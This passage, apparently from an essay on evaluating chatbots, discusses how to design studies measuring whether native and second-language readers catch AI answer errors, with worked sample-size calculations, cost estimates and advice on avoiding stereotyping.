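Asking people whether an answer is wrong makes them more suspicious of it, so half the participants could be asked only for their final decision. Afterwards, evaluators could ask all participants to explain what each answer meant. The explanations would help distinguish participants who misread a false claim, and need clearer language, from those who understood and believed it, and need better evidence.

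To calculate each group's undetected error rate, the researchers would multiply the share of errors the group misses by the chatbot's error rate on the questions that group actually asks. They should also publish each group's false alarms, meaning the correct answers it rejects, because a group that rejected every answer would have no undetected errors but would get no benefit from the chatbot.

### Separating proficiency from education, culture and experience with AI

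Testing the same people in both languages, as Muda and colleagues did with news headlines, rules out differences in schooling and experience with AI. Having two groups with opposite first languages also shows whether the answers are easier to judge in one language for everyone. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Reader's first language | Errors caught in Portuguese | Errors caught in English |
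|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 58% | 46% |
| English | 45% | 55% |

Portuguese speakers do 12 points better in Portuguese than in English, and English speakers do 10 points better in English than in Portuguese. The average, 11 points, is the advantage of reading in a first language. The Portuguese answers are easier for both groups to judge, which adds 1 point to the first gap and takes 1 from the second.

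The effects of culture are harder to separate from those of proficiency, because a reader may trust one language more than the other. False alarms, where readers mark correct answers as wrong, help to reveal this. Different habits of hedging could also affect the results. The researchers could first test answers without hedges, then add hedges in a separate experiment after native speakers have rated their strength.

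Comparisons between immigrants and locals need more care. Immigrants may know less about local rules, so everyone could first read a short briefing on the subject in their first language. Researchers should also record participants' schooling and previous chatbot use, and compare people who are similar in both. A practice session would help people new to AI learn how the chatbot works. These steps would not remove differences that researchers did not measure.

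Since researchers can't randomly assign people a level of English, they can instead randomly assign them an easy or difficult version of a text with the same false claims. Suppose native speakers catch 55% of the errors in the difficult version and second-language readers catch 46%, while in the easy version native speakers catch 56% and second-language readers catch 54%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, which is strong evidence that the difficulty of the language caused most of it. Education alone could not explain the change, because readers were assigned to the versions at random.

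### How many people to test

Suppose native speakers really catch 60% of errors and second-language readers catch 50%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and they accept a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. With one wrong answer per person, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

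The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next term measures how much individual results vary, and the last is the square of the difference between the groups. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the study needs about 390 people per group. If the true figures were 55% and 50%, it would need about 1,560 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

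Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people, but 390 people with one answer each provide more information than 39 people with ten. Someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next, so her results partly repeat one another. If each person judges k wrong answers and the correlation between her results is r, then:

people per group = 390 × [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

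| Wrong answers per person | People per group if r = 0.2 | People per group if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 140 | 203 |
| 10 | 109 | 179 |
| 20 | 94 | 168 |

The gains from showing each participant more wrong answers soon diminish if that participant's results are highly correlated from one answer to the next. The correlation may well be high when participants can look things up, since Yazan and colleagues found that many people checked either every answer or none. Five wrong answers among 25 would be a reasonable compromise, because a session with 20 wrong answers among 100 would tire people out.

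Testing the same people in two languages requires even fewer participants, because each person's carefulness affects their results in both languages. If each person checks five wrong chatbot answers in each language, and their results on any two answers have a correlation of 0.2, whether in the same language or different ones, about 62 people in total would be enough to detect the same 10-point difference.

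These figures are based on the assumption that the errors are about equally hard to spot. Some are much harder than others, so the researchers should draw from a large pool, perhaps 60 wrong answers, and give each person a different selection. Otherwise they may learn only how people respond to five particular mistakes.

### Cost, coverage and the risk of stereotyping

Such studies cost more than running a benchmark. If two groups of 140 people read 25 answers per person, they would read 7,000 answers in total. At a minute and a half per answer, that would take 175 hours, plus the work of writing and translating the material. But institutes already pay for human work on this scale. In their first joint test, people had about 1,400 responses to label in each language with a full set of prompts.

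Evaluators also wouldn't have to repeat the reader study for every new model. They could measure each model's error rate and combine it with recent figures on how many errors readers miss. They would need new figures if models began to make different kinds of errors, for example if nearly all the remaining errors were subtle.

No programme could cover all the world's languages, let alone every combination of a reader's first language and the language of an answer. Thirty languages give 870 combinations in which the two differ. Only 29 of these involve people reading English as a second language. Researchers could start with these, because so many people use chatbots in English.

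The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers, with full tests for some and a minimum check for the rest. To measure error-catching, evaluators could run the full experiment in the top tier and a smaller version in the next, and have native speakers regularly check a random sample of answers in the others. But languages with few speakers, where models may make the most errors, would get the weakest tests. Evaluators could reduce this problem by assigning languages to tiers based on likely harm as well as number of speakers.

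A study that compares language groups could also encourage people to treat all second-language users as poor readers, which a difference in averages doesn't justify. Suppose native speakers catch 60% of errors on average and second-language readers catch 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. If ability follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen second-language reader will catch more errors than a randomly chosen native speaker about a third of the time.

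Researchers can avoid stereotyping if they report results by tested proficiency rather than nationality and show the spread within each group. They should also include native speakers who read poorly, since they may need the same help as language learners. If simpler wording turns out to help people catch errors, a chatbot could offer it to everyone without having to guess who needs it.
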